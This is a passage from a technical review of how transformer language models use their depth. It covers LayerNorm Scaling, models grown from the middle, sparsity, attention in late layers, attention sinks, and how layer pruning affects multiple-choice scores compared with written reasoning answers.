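In their largest experiment, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 20 billion tokens, the scaling lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50, or perplexity from about 14.7 to 12.2. They examined the effect on individual layers only at 130 million parameters. There, deleting a deep layer lowered accuracy more with the scaling than without it, and the damage from deleting a layer varied less across the stack.

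It is less clear that the scaling helps for the reason given. If each layer in the worked example added a vector in proportion to its scaled input, layer $l$ would add a vector of length $1/\sqrt{l}$. The stream would grow much more slowly, but after 64 layers the next contribution would turn it by only 3.3 degrees, compared with 7.1 degrees without the scaling. Smaller inputs keep the stream short but also shrink what late layers add to it, so any stronger role for late layers has to come from how the weights adapt during training.

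Most of the perplexity improvement from LayerNorm Scaling can also be achieved without keeping the variance low. An older method, scaled initialisation, shrinks some of the weights at the start of training. In the 130-million-parameter model it lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 26.04, about 70% of the improvement from LayerNorm Scaling, although the variance in the deep layers still climbed about as high as with ordinary pre-norm.

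### Growing a model from the middle

If training causes the problem, a different training procedure might fix it without any change in architecture. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, studied models that start shallow and gain layers as they train. MIDAS, an existing method, starts with a block of four layers. At each stage it copies the middle block, inserts the copy next to the original, and continues training, so the two can develop differently. The researchers' variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle of the stack, even when they belong to two different blocks.

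They trained models with 360 million parameters on 200 billion tokens and models with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers on 400 billion tokens. The table shows the larger models' results. "Reasoning primitives" are short artificial tasks, such as keeping track of the values of variables.

| Training method | Loss on held-out text | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
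| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

Growing the model thus improved reasoning without improving text prediction, and MIDAS trained 1.29 times as fast as the standard method. The reasoning gain was less consistent in the smaller models, where MIDAS scored slightly below standard training on the primitives. After extra training on mathematical web pages, the larger grown models kept a lead of 10 points or more on the primitives, but their lead on word problems shrank to about one point.

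The grown models also relied more on their late layers, since skipping one reduced their accuracy substantially more than it reduced the standard model's. On a variable-tracking task, Kapl and colleagues used a tuned lens to read an answer at each depth. The standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE.

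Growing a model leaves a repeating pattern in its middle layers. In a model grown with MIDAS, the third layer of each four-layer block draws directly on almost all the layers before it, and skipping the second layer disrupts later computation the most. Swapping whole blocks does little harm, but reversing four consecutive layers does serious damage, especially when the four span two blocks. In the standard model, reversing later layers does fairly little damage, as the refinement view predicts.

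These results support the view that weak late layers are a product of training, but they count against pre-norm as the only cause, since the grown and standard models have the same architecture. They also conflict with Sun, Song and colleagues' account of LayerNorm Scaling. When Kapl and colleagues tested that method, it produced lower depth scores than standard training, and the answers settled at earlier layers. It still improved the reasoning primitives by almost 10 points, which suggests that a model can get better without using its late layers more. The method also didn't improve the larger model's loss. The benefit may fade in longer training, since Sun, Song and colleagues used at most 20 billion tokens.

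### Sparsity and depth

Some common design choices may limit the growth of the stream as a side effect. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, group several of them under "sparsity", which they use to mean anything that reduces how many parts of the network interact. These choices include weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, and long training texts, over which attention concentrates on a smaller share of the tokens. They also include grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many MLPs for each token.

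To measure how much of its depth a model uses, the researchers replaced one layer at a time with the best linear map. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%. In four models of equal width, the effective layers numbered 12 of 12, 13 of 16, 15 of 24 and 18 of 32 (the paper's text gives a lower share, 75%, for the 12-layer model). Deeper models therefore had more effective layers, but these made up a smaller share of the total.

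This is a high threshold for counting a layer as effective. The 32-layer model had a perplexity of 13.47, so a layer would count as ineffective even if replacing it with a linear layer raised perplexity to 17. Deleting a layer may also harm the model even when a linear layer could replace it, so the measure doesn't show that the remaining 14 layers were unnecessary.

With moderate weight decay, perplexity in a model with 1.2 billion parameters fell from 15.63 to 14.83, and the effective share of layers rose from 75% to 81%. Lower variance is evidently not enough to make late layers effective, since stronger decay reduced the variance further but lowered the effective share to 69%. At the highest setting, the model collapsed.

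The other changes had modest effects. The strongest form of sharing between attention heads halved the variance but raised the number of effective layers only from 13 to 14, and perplexity hardly changed. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion for each token, had an effective share of 94% and a perplexity of 13.82, compared with 81% and 14.52 for an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters. But the mixture-of-experts model had seven times as many parameters in total, so its better predictions may not be due to sparsity.

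Doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers at a fixed 1.2 billion parameters had lowered average accuracy on two multiple-choice tests by half a point and the effective share from 75% to 53%. Muhtar and colleagues then combined longer texts, weight decay, grouped-query attention and mixture-of-experts layers. With these changes, the 32-layer model reached an average accuracy of 44.1%, more than four points above the 16-layer one, and its effective share rose to 75%. The effective share is measured across all layers, so it does not show whether the late layers in particular became harder to remove. Muhtar and colleagues describe their theory, too, as qualitative, because it leaves out normalisation and the way weights and activations affect each other during training.

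### Training with hundreds of layers

Very deep models are a harder test of the remedies, because the dilution should get worse with every layer. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model with LayerNorm Scaling, suggests that the method may matter more at greater depth. But in *LayerRoPE* (2026), which compared models with up to 512 layers, the loss with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256 and regressed only at 512. Training with post-norm failed at 192 layers and beyond. The paper's own design was the only one that improved almost steadily up to 512 layers, although the result at that depth comes from a single run.

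*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* attributes post-norm's failures to the residual path, where the gradient fades before it reaches the early layers. Its post-norm design, KEEL, modifies that path to preserve the gradient. KEEL trained stably with more than 1,000 layers and predicted text better than pre-norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers.

Since these gains grow or persist with depth, the added layers must be useful in some way. But a lower loss is not enough to tell which layers are responsible. The late layers might build on earlier results, or the model might spread the same refinement more effectively over the whole stack. The pre-norm results also limit how severe the curse of depth can be, because a pre-norm model would have stopped improving long before its 256th layer if deep layers were close to useless.

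### An ensemble of similar layers

Late layers could be individually weak even if nothing went wrong in training. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might use depth. In compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those in the layers below. In procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along a smooth path, and more layers allow finer steps. In ensemble averaging, many layers make similar but imperfect estimates, and their errors partly cancel.

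To tell these apart, they first measured how far each layer turns the stream. For 99.6% of tokens in Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle, and most layers between them turned it by similar small angles. The remaining tokens, usually the first in a document, stopped changing early. Under compositional assembly, simple tokens should stop changing early and difficult ones should continue, so this even pattern counts against it. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so deeper models seem to divide the work into smaller steps.

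The even angles also fit poorly with the dilution account, which predicts smaller turns at later layers of a model. In Pythia 410M, the length of the stream changed little across the middle layers. The residual growth that Sun, Song and colleagues describe may therefore be strong in some pre-norm models and weak in others.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues then estimated how depth affects loss. They fitted about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which vary in size and training data, with the formula

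$$L = L_0 + a\,m^{-\alpha} + b\,\ell^{-\beta} + c\,D^{-\gamma}$$

Here $m$ is the width of the model, $\ell$ the number of layers, $D$ the amount of training text, and $L_0$ the loss that no model can avoid. The fit gives the other constants, including an exponent for depth, $\beta$, of 1.2 ± 0.3. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

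Ensemble averaging would produce this exponent, because averaging $\ell$ independent estimates divides the squared error by $\ell$. Procedural assembly can also produce a power law, so the fit alone doesn't distinguish the two. The contributions of neighbouring layers in the language models were only weakly correlated, which doesn't look like a smooth path, but there was no reference value to judge this by.

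Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained small networks without attention, 6 to 48 layers deep, to imitate a 128-layer network. When each layer of the 128-layer network had its own random weights, so that its states followed no smooth path, the depth exponent was about 1 under all conditions. When all its layers shared the same weights and the path was smooth, the exponent started near 1 but rose towards 3 as training continued. So an exponent near 1 could also come from a smooth process that the model has not finished learning. After comparing these networks with the language models, they favour ensemble averaging as the explanation for most layers.

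This would explain why a model can lose one layer so easily and still benefit from having many. Averaging 23 estimates instead of 24 raises the squared error by only 4%, while averaging 12 doubles it. This explanation also differs from the curse of depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that the inefficiency comes from residual networks themselves and from the functions that language models have to learn. If so, a new normalisation scheme might lower the loss without making layers build on each other, and models would need a different architecture to use depth compositionally. MoEUT, which reuses its weights at different depths, did use more of its depth. But the grown models of Kapl and colleagues came to depend more on their late layers with an ordinary residual architecture, so architecture is not the only factor.

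### Whether the remedies work at full scale

The remedies have so far succeeded in much smaller training runs than those behind deployed models. Sun, Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1% as much text as was used for Llama 2 7B. The direct evidence that late layers became harder to remove comes from models with 130 million parameters for LayerNorm Scaling and up to 1.7 billion for depth growth. Llama 3.1 70B, where Csordás and colleagues found such a weak second half, has about 40 times as many parameters as the largest of these models.

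Grouped-query attention is an exception, because developers already use it in large models, including Llama 3.1 70B, to save memory and computation. This form of sparsity may help a model with 1.2 billion parameters use its depth, but it did not prevent the sharp drop in layer contributions halfway up Llama 3.1 70B.

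## Whether late layers need attention to earlier tokens

Only attention moves information between tokens. If late layers only rework what the current token's residual stream already holds, as the refinement view expects, they should not need attention to earlier tokens. A late layer that still retrieves information from those tokens does more than refine. Csordás and colleagues found that attention contributions fall more steeply than MLP contributions past the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, but a small contribution can still carry the information that determines the answer.

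Late layers might also read from earlier tokens without needing those tokens to pass through the late layers. In "What is the capital of Italy?", the state of "Italy" halfway through the layers may already contain everything the last token will take from it. Csordás and colleagues' skipping experiments showed that later tokens hardly use what late layers write at earlier tokens, but they did not show whether late layers read what early layers wrote there.

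### Changing what late layers can read

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) altered the states of all tokens before the current one, starting at a chosen layer $k$, without retraining the models. They tested three 32-layer models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B) on 194 questions about capital cities, 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given paragraph, and 100 news articles to summarise. These models did badly at adding and subtracting two or three single-digit numbers, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used Llemma 7B, which had further training on mathematics, for that task.

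The mildest test froze the earlier tokens at layer $k$. The layers above still attended to those tokens, but only to their states from layer $k$, while the current token went through the whole stack. Freezing the earlier tokens for the top half of the stack hardly changed accuracy on capitals or arithmetic. On SQuAD, freezing did little harm to Llama 2 from about layer 20 and to Yi from layer 25, but Mistral matched its normal score only from layer 30. In most of these cases, the useful processing of earlier tokens was complete well before the top layer, which agrees with Csordás and colleagues.

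This test doesn't show whether the late layers need to attend to earlier tokens, because they could still attend to the frozen states. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the earlier tokens' states at layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled the numbers within each vector. On the capitals questions, the models tolerated this in about the top 30% of the stack, except Llemma, which tolerated it only in the top 10%. On SQuAD, Llama 2 regained its normal score once $k$ reached 25–27, while Mistral and Yi never fully did.

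When a head attends to a state that has been replaced with noise, it adds random content to the current token, and this may lower accuracy even if the missing information wasn't needed. Swapping in a realistic state avoids this problem. When the researchers replaced the hidden state of "Italy" with that of "France" from another prompt, the models answered "Paris" if the swap came early and "Rome" if it came in roughly the top third of the layers. By that depth, the needed information from the country's name had apparently already reached the last token.

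Finally, they removed the attention sublayers from layer $k$ upward and kept the MLPs. On capitals, SQuAD and summaries, the effect was similar to that of shuffling, and some models tolerated the removal. For example, Llama 2 kept its SQuAD score without attention above layer 27. On arithmetic, accuracy always fell to chance.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model has to use attention in every layer because every token in a sum is critical, but their noise results make this doubtful. Llemma did about as well as usual when the earlier tokens held only noise in the top tenth of the layers, so it can hardly have been using the numbers there. Removing attention also removes what a token gets by attending to itself, along with any constant output that later layers rely on, and either loss might explain the collapse. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested arithmetic only on Llemma, so the cause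 could be the model rather than the task.

### Removing attention and MLPs separately

If late layers mostly process information already present at each token's position, they should depend more on their MLPs than on their attention. Tyukin and colleagues removed either the attention or the MLPs from the last third of the layers in two Llama 2 models, without retraining. The average in the table covers HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC's science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

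| Removed from the last third | 7B: average | 7B: HellaSwag | 7B: MMLU | 13B: average | 13B: HellaSwag | 13B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.3% | 78.6% | 46.6% | 58.5% | 82.1% | 55.4% |
| Attention | 52.5% | 77.0% | 39.4% | 56.8% | 80.1% | 51.3% |
| MLPs | 43.4% | 52.5% | 43.9% | 48.2% | 56.9% | 53.4% |
| Whole layers | 42.1% | 46.8% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 51.8% |

On average, the 13B model lost 1.7 points without late attention and 10.3 without late MLPs. The paper's text gives 13.1 for the MLPs, which matches the result for whole layers. Keeping the attention in the last layer made almost no difference.

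The comparison is somewhat unequal, because an MLP in Llama 2 7B has about twice as many parameters as the attention in the same layer. More importantly, the result reverses on MMLU, where both models lost more without late attention than without late MLPs, and the 7B model did slightly worse without late attention than without the whole layers. One possible reason is that an MMLU answer is a letter, which the model must match with an option earlier in the prompt, whereas HellaSwag only requires it to judge how likely each continuation is. The averages don't show this difference between benchmarks, and they understate the damage because TruthfulQA scores rose when Tyukin and colleagues removed late sublayers of either kind.

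### Heads that attend to the first token

Attention patterns may explain why models can lose so much late attention. Softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the first token, often a fixed marker that opens every text and carries no meaning of its own. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

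Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, score each head by the average weight that it gives the first token:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \alpha_{t,0}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $\alpha_{t,0}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to the first token. They computed the scores on MMLU questions for Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, then switched off one head at a time. Switching off a high-scoring head barely changed MMLU accuracy in any of the three models. Switching off a low-scoring head had more varied effects, and for some of these heads accuracy clearly dropped.

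High scores were most common in the deeper layers, where switching off a single head had almost no effect on average. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, early heads had low scores but could also be removed one at a time with little effect. In some early layers of Llama 3.1, scores were high but removing a head occasionally hurt performance. Attention to the first token therefore can't be the only reason why a head is dispensable. The Llama and Qwen models also have more than 1,000 heads each, so removing one at a time gives little evidence of what they do together.

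Sok and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads all at once, without retraining. They left the first and last layers unchanged. The table shows scores before and after removing an eighth of the heads.

| Model | Eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K (math problems) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% | 34.8% → 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 49.1% → 44.5% | 36.6% → 32.9% |
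| Qwen3 4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% | 75.0% → 54.3% |

The sink score is useful for choosing components, since choosing them by the size of their weights instead left GSM8K scores below 2% in all three models. But the heads evidently matter for some tasks, because Qwen3 4B lost more than half of its GSM8K score, even though it lost less than a point on the multiple-choice tests.

This may be because the score is an average. A head that puts all its weight on the first token for 90 tokens out of 100, and attends to something essential for the other ten, still scores at least 0.9. The scores also come from MMLU questions, and a head that is inactive on those may be active in a long calculation.

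In the same study, Sok and colleagues also compared two ways of removing 12.5% of Gemma 3 4B's parameters. Removing four whole layers left an average score of 58.9%, whereas removing only attention left 33.1%, close to guessing. Attention accounts for so few of this model's parameters that removing 12.5% meant taking attention out of 23 of the 34 layers. The model does badly without attention in most of its layers, but this doesn't show that it needs attention in the late ones, so the result doesn't clearly contradict Tyukin and colleagues.

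Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at sinks in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* by tracing why a model preferred a wrong token to the right one. Their method works backwards from the difference between the two tokens' scores and divides it among the states in each layer. In 23 mistakes by Qwen3 0.6B, which has 28 layers, the first token's influence grew from the early layers to the late ones, as the sink account predicts.

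The influence of the other tokens peaked in the middle layers but did not disappear after that. Excluding the first token, they supplied about half of the total influence in the last nine layers, and the current token's own state supplied the rest. Their contribution changed most sharply near the top, around layers 23 and 24. The sample is small and includes only mistakes that a simpler analysis of the input had failed to explain. The model is also tiny, and Tan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Still, the results give little support to the idea that late layers ignore the rest of the text.

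### Copying a name from the prompt

The best evidence that late attention can matter comes from a very simple task. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the 36-layer Qwen3 8B prompts that mention a name and then ask for it. For example, one prompt says "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend" and then asks for the friend's name. They used 100 names in five prompts.

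To find out which layers can fetch the name, they let the last token read it only within a window of consecutive layers:

1. They ran the prompt up to the start of the window and saved the state at the name's position.
2. They inserted this state into a second prompt, which had an unrelated token in place of the name, ran the layers in the window, and saved the state of the last token.
3. They inserted that state into a fresh run of the second prompt at the end of the window and let the model finish its answer.

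Windows in the first half of the stack never produced the name. In the second half, windows of eight layers worked best around layer 20, mostly failed around layer 24, and recovered somewhat near the end. Windows of 12 layers worked best near the end, even though those windows did not include the layers around 20. Attention in the late layers alone can therefore retrieve the name, and two separate groups of layers can do this.

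A model might be able to use these layers without normally relying on them, so He and colleagues also ran the opposite test, blocking attention to the name in eight layers at a time and leaving all other attention weights unchanged. Blocking layers in the first half caused few or no errors. Blocking layers in the second half caused many, with the most just past the midpoint and at the very end. Between these two regions, blocking the layers near 24 did almost no harm to copying in four of the five prompts.

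Early attention contributes less directly. When He and colleagues stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, the model often gave a different version of it, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the prompts, it often failed to name the right person. Restoring this attention in only layers 5 and 6 substantially improved the answers to these two prompts. The model nearly always failed when its last token could attend only to the surrounding words, so those words seemed to help the last token find the name rather than store a copy of it.

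This result is compatible with the capitals experiment. The word "Rome" is not in the question, so the model has to recall it, and can do so once the last token's representation encodes which country the question is about. In a copying task, the answer is in the prompt, and the late layers can copy it directly from there. The freezing results are also compatible with copying, because later layers can still read a name after its representation is frozen. But He and colleagues tested only one model, and copying may happen at a different depth in others.

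### How complex attention is at each depth

Late attention could also be necessary but simple. Before softmax, a head gives each pair of tokens a score $A_{ij}$ for how strongly token $i$ should attend to token $j$. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, split the scores into a mutual part $F$ and a directional part $R$:

$$F_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} + A_{ji}}{2}, \qquad R_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - A_{ji}}{2}$$

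If "cat" gives "the" a score of 3 and "the" gives "cat" a score of 1, the mutual part is their average, 2, and the directional part is each score's difference from that average, +1 from "cat" to "the" and −1 from "the" to "cat". For each head, the study estimated how many independent patterns the directional part contains. It then simplified one layer at a time, keeping only the strongest directional pattern and reducing the mutual part to a single number per head.

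In a standard model with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, simplifying the eighth layer raised perplexity the most, by 12.9%. Simplifying either of the last two layers raised it by only 1.5–1.7%. The number of directional patterns also peaked at the eighth layer, although the last layer still had more than the first. On this evidence, attention is most complex somewhat past the middle and simpler in the last layers.

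The same study reports the opposite profile for a special form of attention that trains without layer normalisation. Simplifying any of the first six layers worsened performance by less than 0.1%, while simplifying the last worsened it by 55.6%. But this model predicted text much worse than the standard one, with a perplexity of 37.4 compared with 27.9. When Jamil and Kapadia put normalisation back, the number of patterns again peaked before the end of the stack. The steady rise towards the top is therefore weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

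They also trained standard models with a less expressive form of attention, which takes less compute, in the early layers. Using it in the first four of 12 layers raised perplexity by only 1.4%, compared with 7.0% for the first seven and 11.8% for the first ten. This suggests that the earliest layers can work with simple attention if the model is trained with it from the start. But the study includes no model with simpler attention in only the last four layers, so it can't show whether early or late layers need complex attention less.

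The profile also varies between models. In Pythia 410M, the number of directional patterns fell from 3.9 at the first layer to 2.0, the lowest possible value, at the last. These counts come from six short texts of 10 to 49 tokens. They also include scores from each token to the ones after it, which models such as GPT-2 and Pythia compute but never use.

### An experiment that could settle it

The existing tests use different models, tasks and replacements for attention. A better test would ask one large, current model to recall facts, copy names and do arithmetic. Researchers would block the token that produces the answer from attending to any earlier token in the layers above a chosen one. They would still let it attend to itself, and would replace what each head usually brings from earlier tokens with the average of that contribution over many texts. The upper layers would then receive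 roughly their usual input, but attention would bring them no information from the prompt's earlier tokens.

If accuracy on all three tasks survived blocking attention to earlier tokens from about the same depth onward, the layers above that depth would only be reworking information the token already held. If recall survived but copying failed, late layers would need this attention only for particular tasks, which averages over multiple-choice tests could easily hide. Arithmetic would show whether Llemma collapsed because it lost access to the numbers or only because it lost the usual output of its attention heads. For longer answers, researchers would have to apply the block at every token the model writes, because heads that seem unnecessary for a one-letter answer may be needed several steps into a calculation.

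## Whether the verdict depends on the test

Most of the scores that held up after layers were deleted come from multiple-choice tests. Most of these tests are scored without having the model write anything. Software computes the probability the model assigns to each given answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. A chatbot, however, has to write its answer. Deleting layers can damage one of these abilities much more than the other, so researchers who remove the same layers but use different tests can reach opposite conclusions about whether those layers mattered.

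### Scoring given answers and writing new ones

For a question $q$ and an option made up of the tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$, the likelihood score is

$$s(o) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(o_t \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer, sometimes after a correction for length. On MMLU, the options are usually four letters, so grading each question means comparing four numbers.

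To generate an answer, the model picks a token from its whole vocabulary, adds it to the text, and repeats with the longer text. The right token has to score higher than every other token, not just the three wrong options. Suppose deleting layers leaves "B" ahead of "A", "C" and "D" but lifts the word "The" above all four. The multiple-choice result stays the same, but the written answer begins with "The" and may or may not go on to be correct.

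Small errors also compound over a long answer. If each token independently has probability $\varepsilon$ of ruining the answer, an $n$-token answer is correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The table shows a hypothetical case where deleting a layer raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.01% to 0.05%.

| Answer | Survives before deletion | Survives after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | 99.99% | 99.95% |
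| A worked solution of 200 tokens | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| Reasoning of 5,000 tokens | 60.7% | 8.2% |

In practice, a model sometimes corrects an earlier error and sometimes builds on it, so its errors are not independent. Longer outputs also do not always expose the damage from deleting layers. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy stayed level over a range of deletions even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

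### The same questions under three protocols

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and runs MMLU in three ways to isolate the effect of the test. The first compares the likelihoods of the answer options, the second scores the likelihood of continuations of the text, and the third has the model write until it reaches an answer.

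Under both likelihood protocols, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to generate text, removing middle and deeper layers also lowered accuracy substantially. Song and colleagues attribute this to the need for multi-step reasoning and consistency over long stretches of text. In some cases the cause may be simpler, because an answer that isn't in the expected format also counts as wrong.

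Their other likelihood tests also made the late layers look dispensable. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a middle or late one had almost no effect and occasionally raised it. In key-value retrieval, where the model has to find the value paired with a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when any later layer was removed, perhaps because the remaining layers could do the same job. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by at most 6 points by the standard measure, though removing some middle layers also lowered it.

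The results were very different on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. Removing a single layer of Qwen3 8B could lower the score by more than 50 points, and layers 6, 23 and 35 were among those whose removal did the most damage. Layer 35 is the last of the 36 layers, which are numbered from zero, and deletion studies had already found that the last layer is hard to remove without hurting performance. Layer 6 is in the first fifth of the stack. Layer 23 is the most informative of the three because it is two thirds of the way up, where deletion studies often found layers dispensable.

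Switching off any one of certain attention heads in layer 35 lowered the score by about 60 points, while switching off most of the others in that layer had little effect. Song and colleagues call the important ones reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the last layer, so the output of these heads can affect later steps only through the next word. The heads may therefore be necessary for producing the right words rather than for working out the sum.

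The paper's summary, that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, does not fit all of its results. In Llama 3.1 8B and its R1-distilled version, GSM8K accuracy was most sensitive to early and middle layers, with drops of 60 points or more. The deeper layers seemed mainly to stabilise the result. In the distilled model, removing one head lowered accuracy by up to about 3 points at layer 12, 1.5 at layer 18 and 0.8 at layer 30. So these two models depend on more of their layers for written mathematics, but not on the late ones in particular.

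### Reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens

Competition mathematics requires much longer answers than GSM8K. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed the layers with the lowest block influence from Qwen3 8B. MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were removed. Wang and Lyu's team overlaps with that of Song and colleagues.

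The paper says that AIME accuracy collapses after a single deletion, but its more detailed experiments show a less drastic effect. With one layer deleted, Qwen3 8B still improved with more thinking tokens, and it solved about 48% of the problems within 8,192 tokens, averaged over three pruning methods. Its accuracy collapsed after two or three deletions, and longer thinking then no longer helped much. Deleting one layer was enough to badly affect a second model, s1.1 7B. Wang and colleagues removed each of its layers in turn and found that almost every layer mattered for AIME.

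Many of the damaged models generated repetitive text. Wang and colleagues counted a text as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least ten times. Removing one layer, chosen by block influence, raised the share of looping texts from 30% to 83% for s1.1 7B and from 10% to 40% for Qwen3 8B. Removing two layers raised the share for Qwen3 8B to 100%.

Loops explain only part of the drop in accuracy. Fine-tuning on worked solutions almost eliminated them, but accuracy stayed below that of the full model, and the gap widened as the models wrote more. In one example, s1.1 7B repeated a single line about the number 17 before fine-tuning, and afterward wrote a fluent solution with the wrong answer.

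### Arithmetic and brackets

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and tested the models on GSM8K's math problems, HumanEval+'s programming problems and XSUM's one-sentence summaries. Removing particular layers, which differed between models, sharply lowered the math and programming scores. Removing others did almost no harm, including early layers in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama. The summaries mostly held up unless the deletion made the model's text degenerate in general.

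Changes in repetition often didn't match changes in accuracy. Near the sharpest accuracy drops in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely fluent. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made the model ramble after giving a valid answer, so repetition rose but accuracy held.

Some of the errors were basic. In a problem about chickens, a pruned model correctly worked out that there were 32 chickens laying 6 eggs each, but then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. In code, removing layer 23 of 28 from Qwen sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets.

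A wrong product in the middle of a solution might still come from errors that build up over a long answer. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 short questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still substantially lowered accuracy, so accumulated errors cannot explain all of the damage. The layers needed for this test were also not Llama's last ones, so "late layers do the reasoning" is again too simple a summary.

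### How much fine-tuning restores

For larger cuts, Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers, chosen by block influence, and then fine-tuned the models on answers generated by the unpruned versions. This worked much better than fine-tuning on ready-made answers. The table shows how much of the original score each model kept.

| Model | Average of seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | XSUM |
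|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 6.6% |

Guessing inflates the multiple-choice column. Llama kept about 83% of its multiple-choice margin above chance, which is closer to the 76% it kept on GSM8K. For the other models, the gap between the two tests is too large for guessing to explain.

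Training directly for the test recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three pruned models on solutions to GSM8K's training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral's reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

Much longer training might restore more. The study's only example is Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed that was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K. On the first-token arithmetic test, the original model scored 58%. Pruning cut this to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, and the additional training did not restore it. But this is one model with an unusually deep cut, and its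 developers reported better results after more stages of training. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible.

### Answers that a model can pick but not write

Pruning might erase an answer or only stop it from ranking first. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking the same questions in both formats before and after pruning. Their main method, WANDA, set half of the individual weights to zero throughout the network, and they did not remove any layers. The results are therefore evidence about the choice of test, not about which layers perform a function.

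They tested Qwen3 8B on reading questions in nine languages, each with a passage. Of the questions that the full model got right both as multiple choice and in writing, they measured the share that the pruned model still got right as multiple choice but could no longer answer in writing, which they call the dissociation rate. It was 12% for English, 34% for Russian, 35% for Arabic, 39% for Swahili and 50% for Bengali. The overall rate was 28% for Qwen3 8B, 39% for Mistral 7B and 50% for Phi-3-mini.

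In most of these cases the answer's first token still ranked near the top, with a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. When the model always took its top token, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When Wen and colleagues drew ten answers and counted a question as solved if any of them was right, the figure only fell from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding a single worked example to the prompt also closed most of the gap between the full and pruned models in several languages.

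Strict marking may inflate the dissociation rate. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the full model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The second answer is true but less precise, and the marking scheme counts it as wrong because it does not contain the expected text. Such answers show a loss of precision, but hardly a failure to answer.

The pattern also depends on the model. In the smaller Qwen3 models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as accuracy on written answers, so those models had apparently lost the ability to recognise the answers too.

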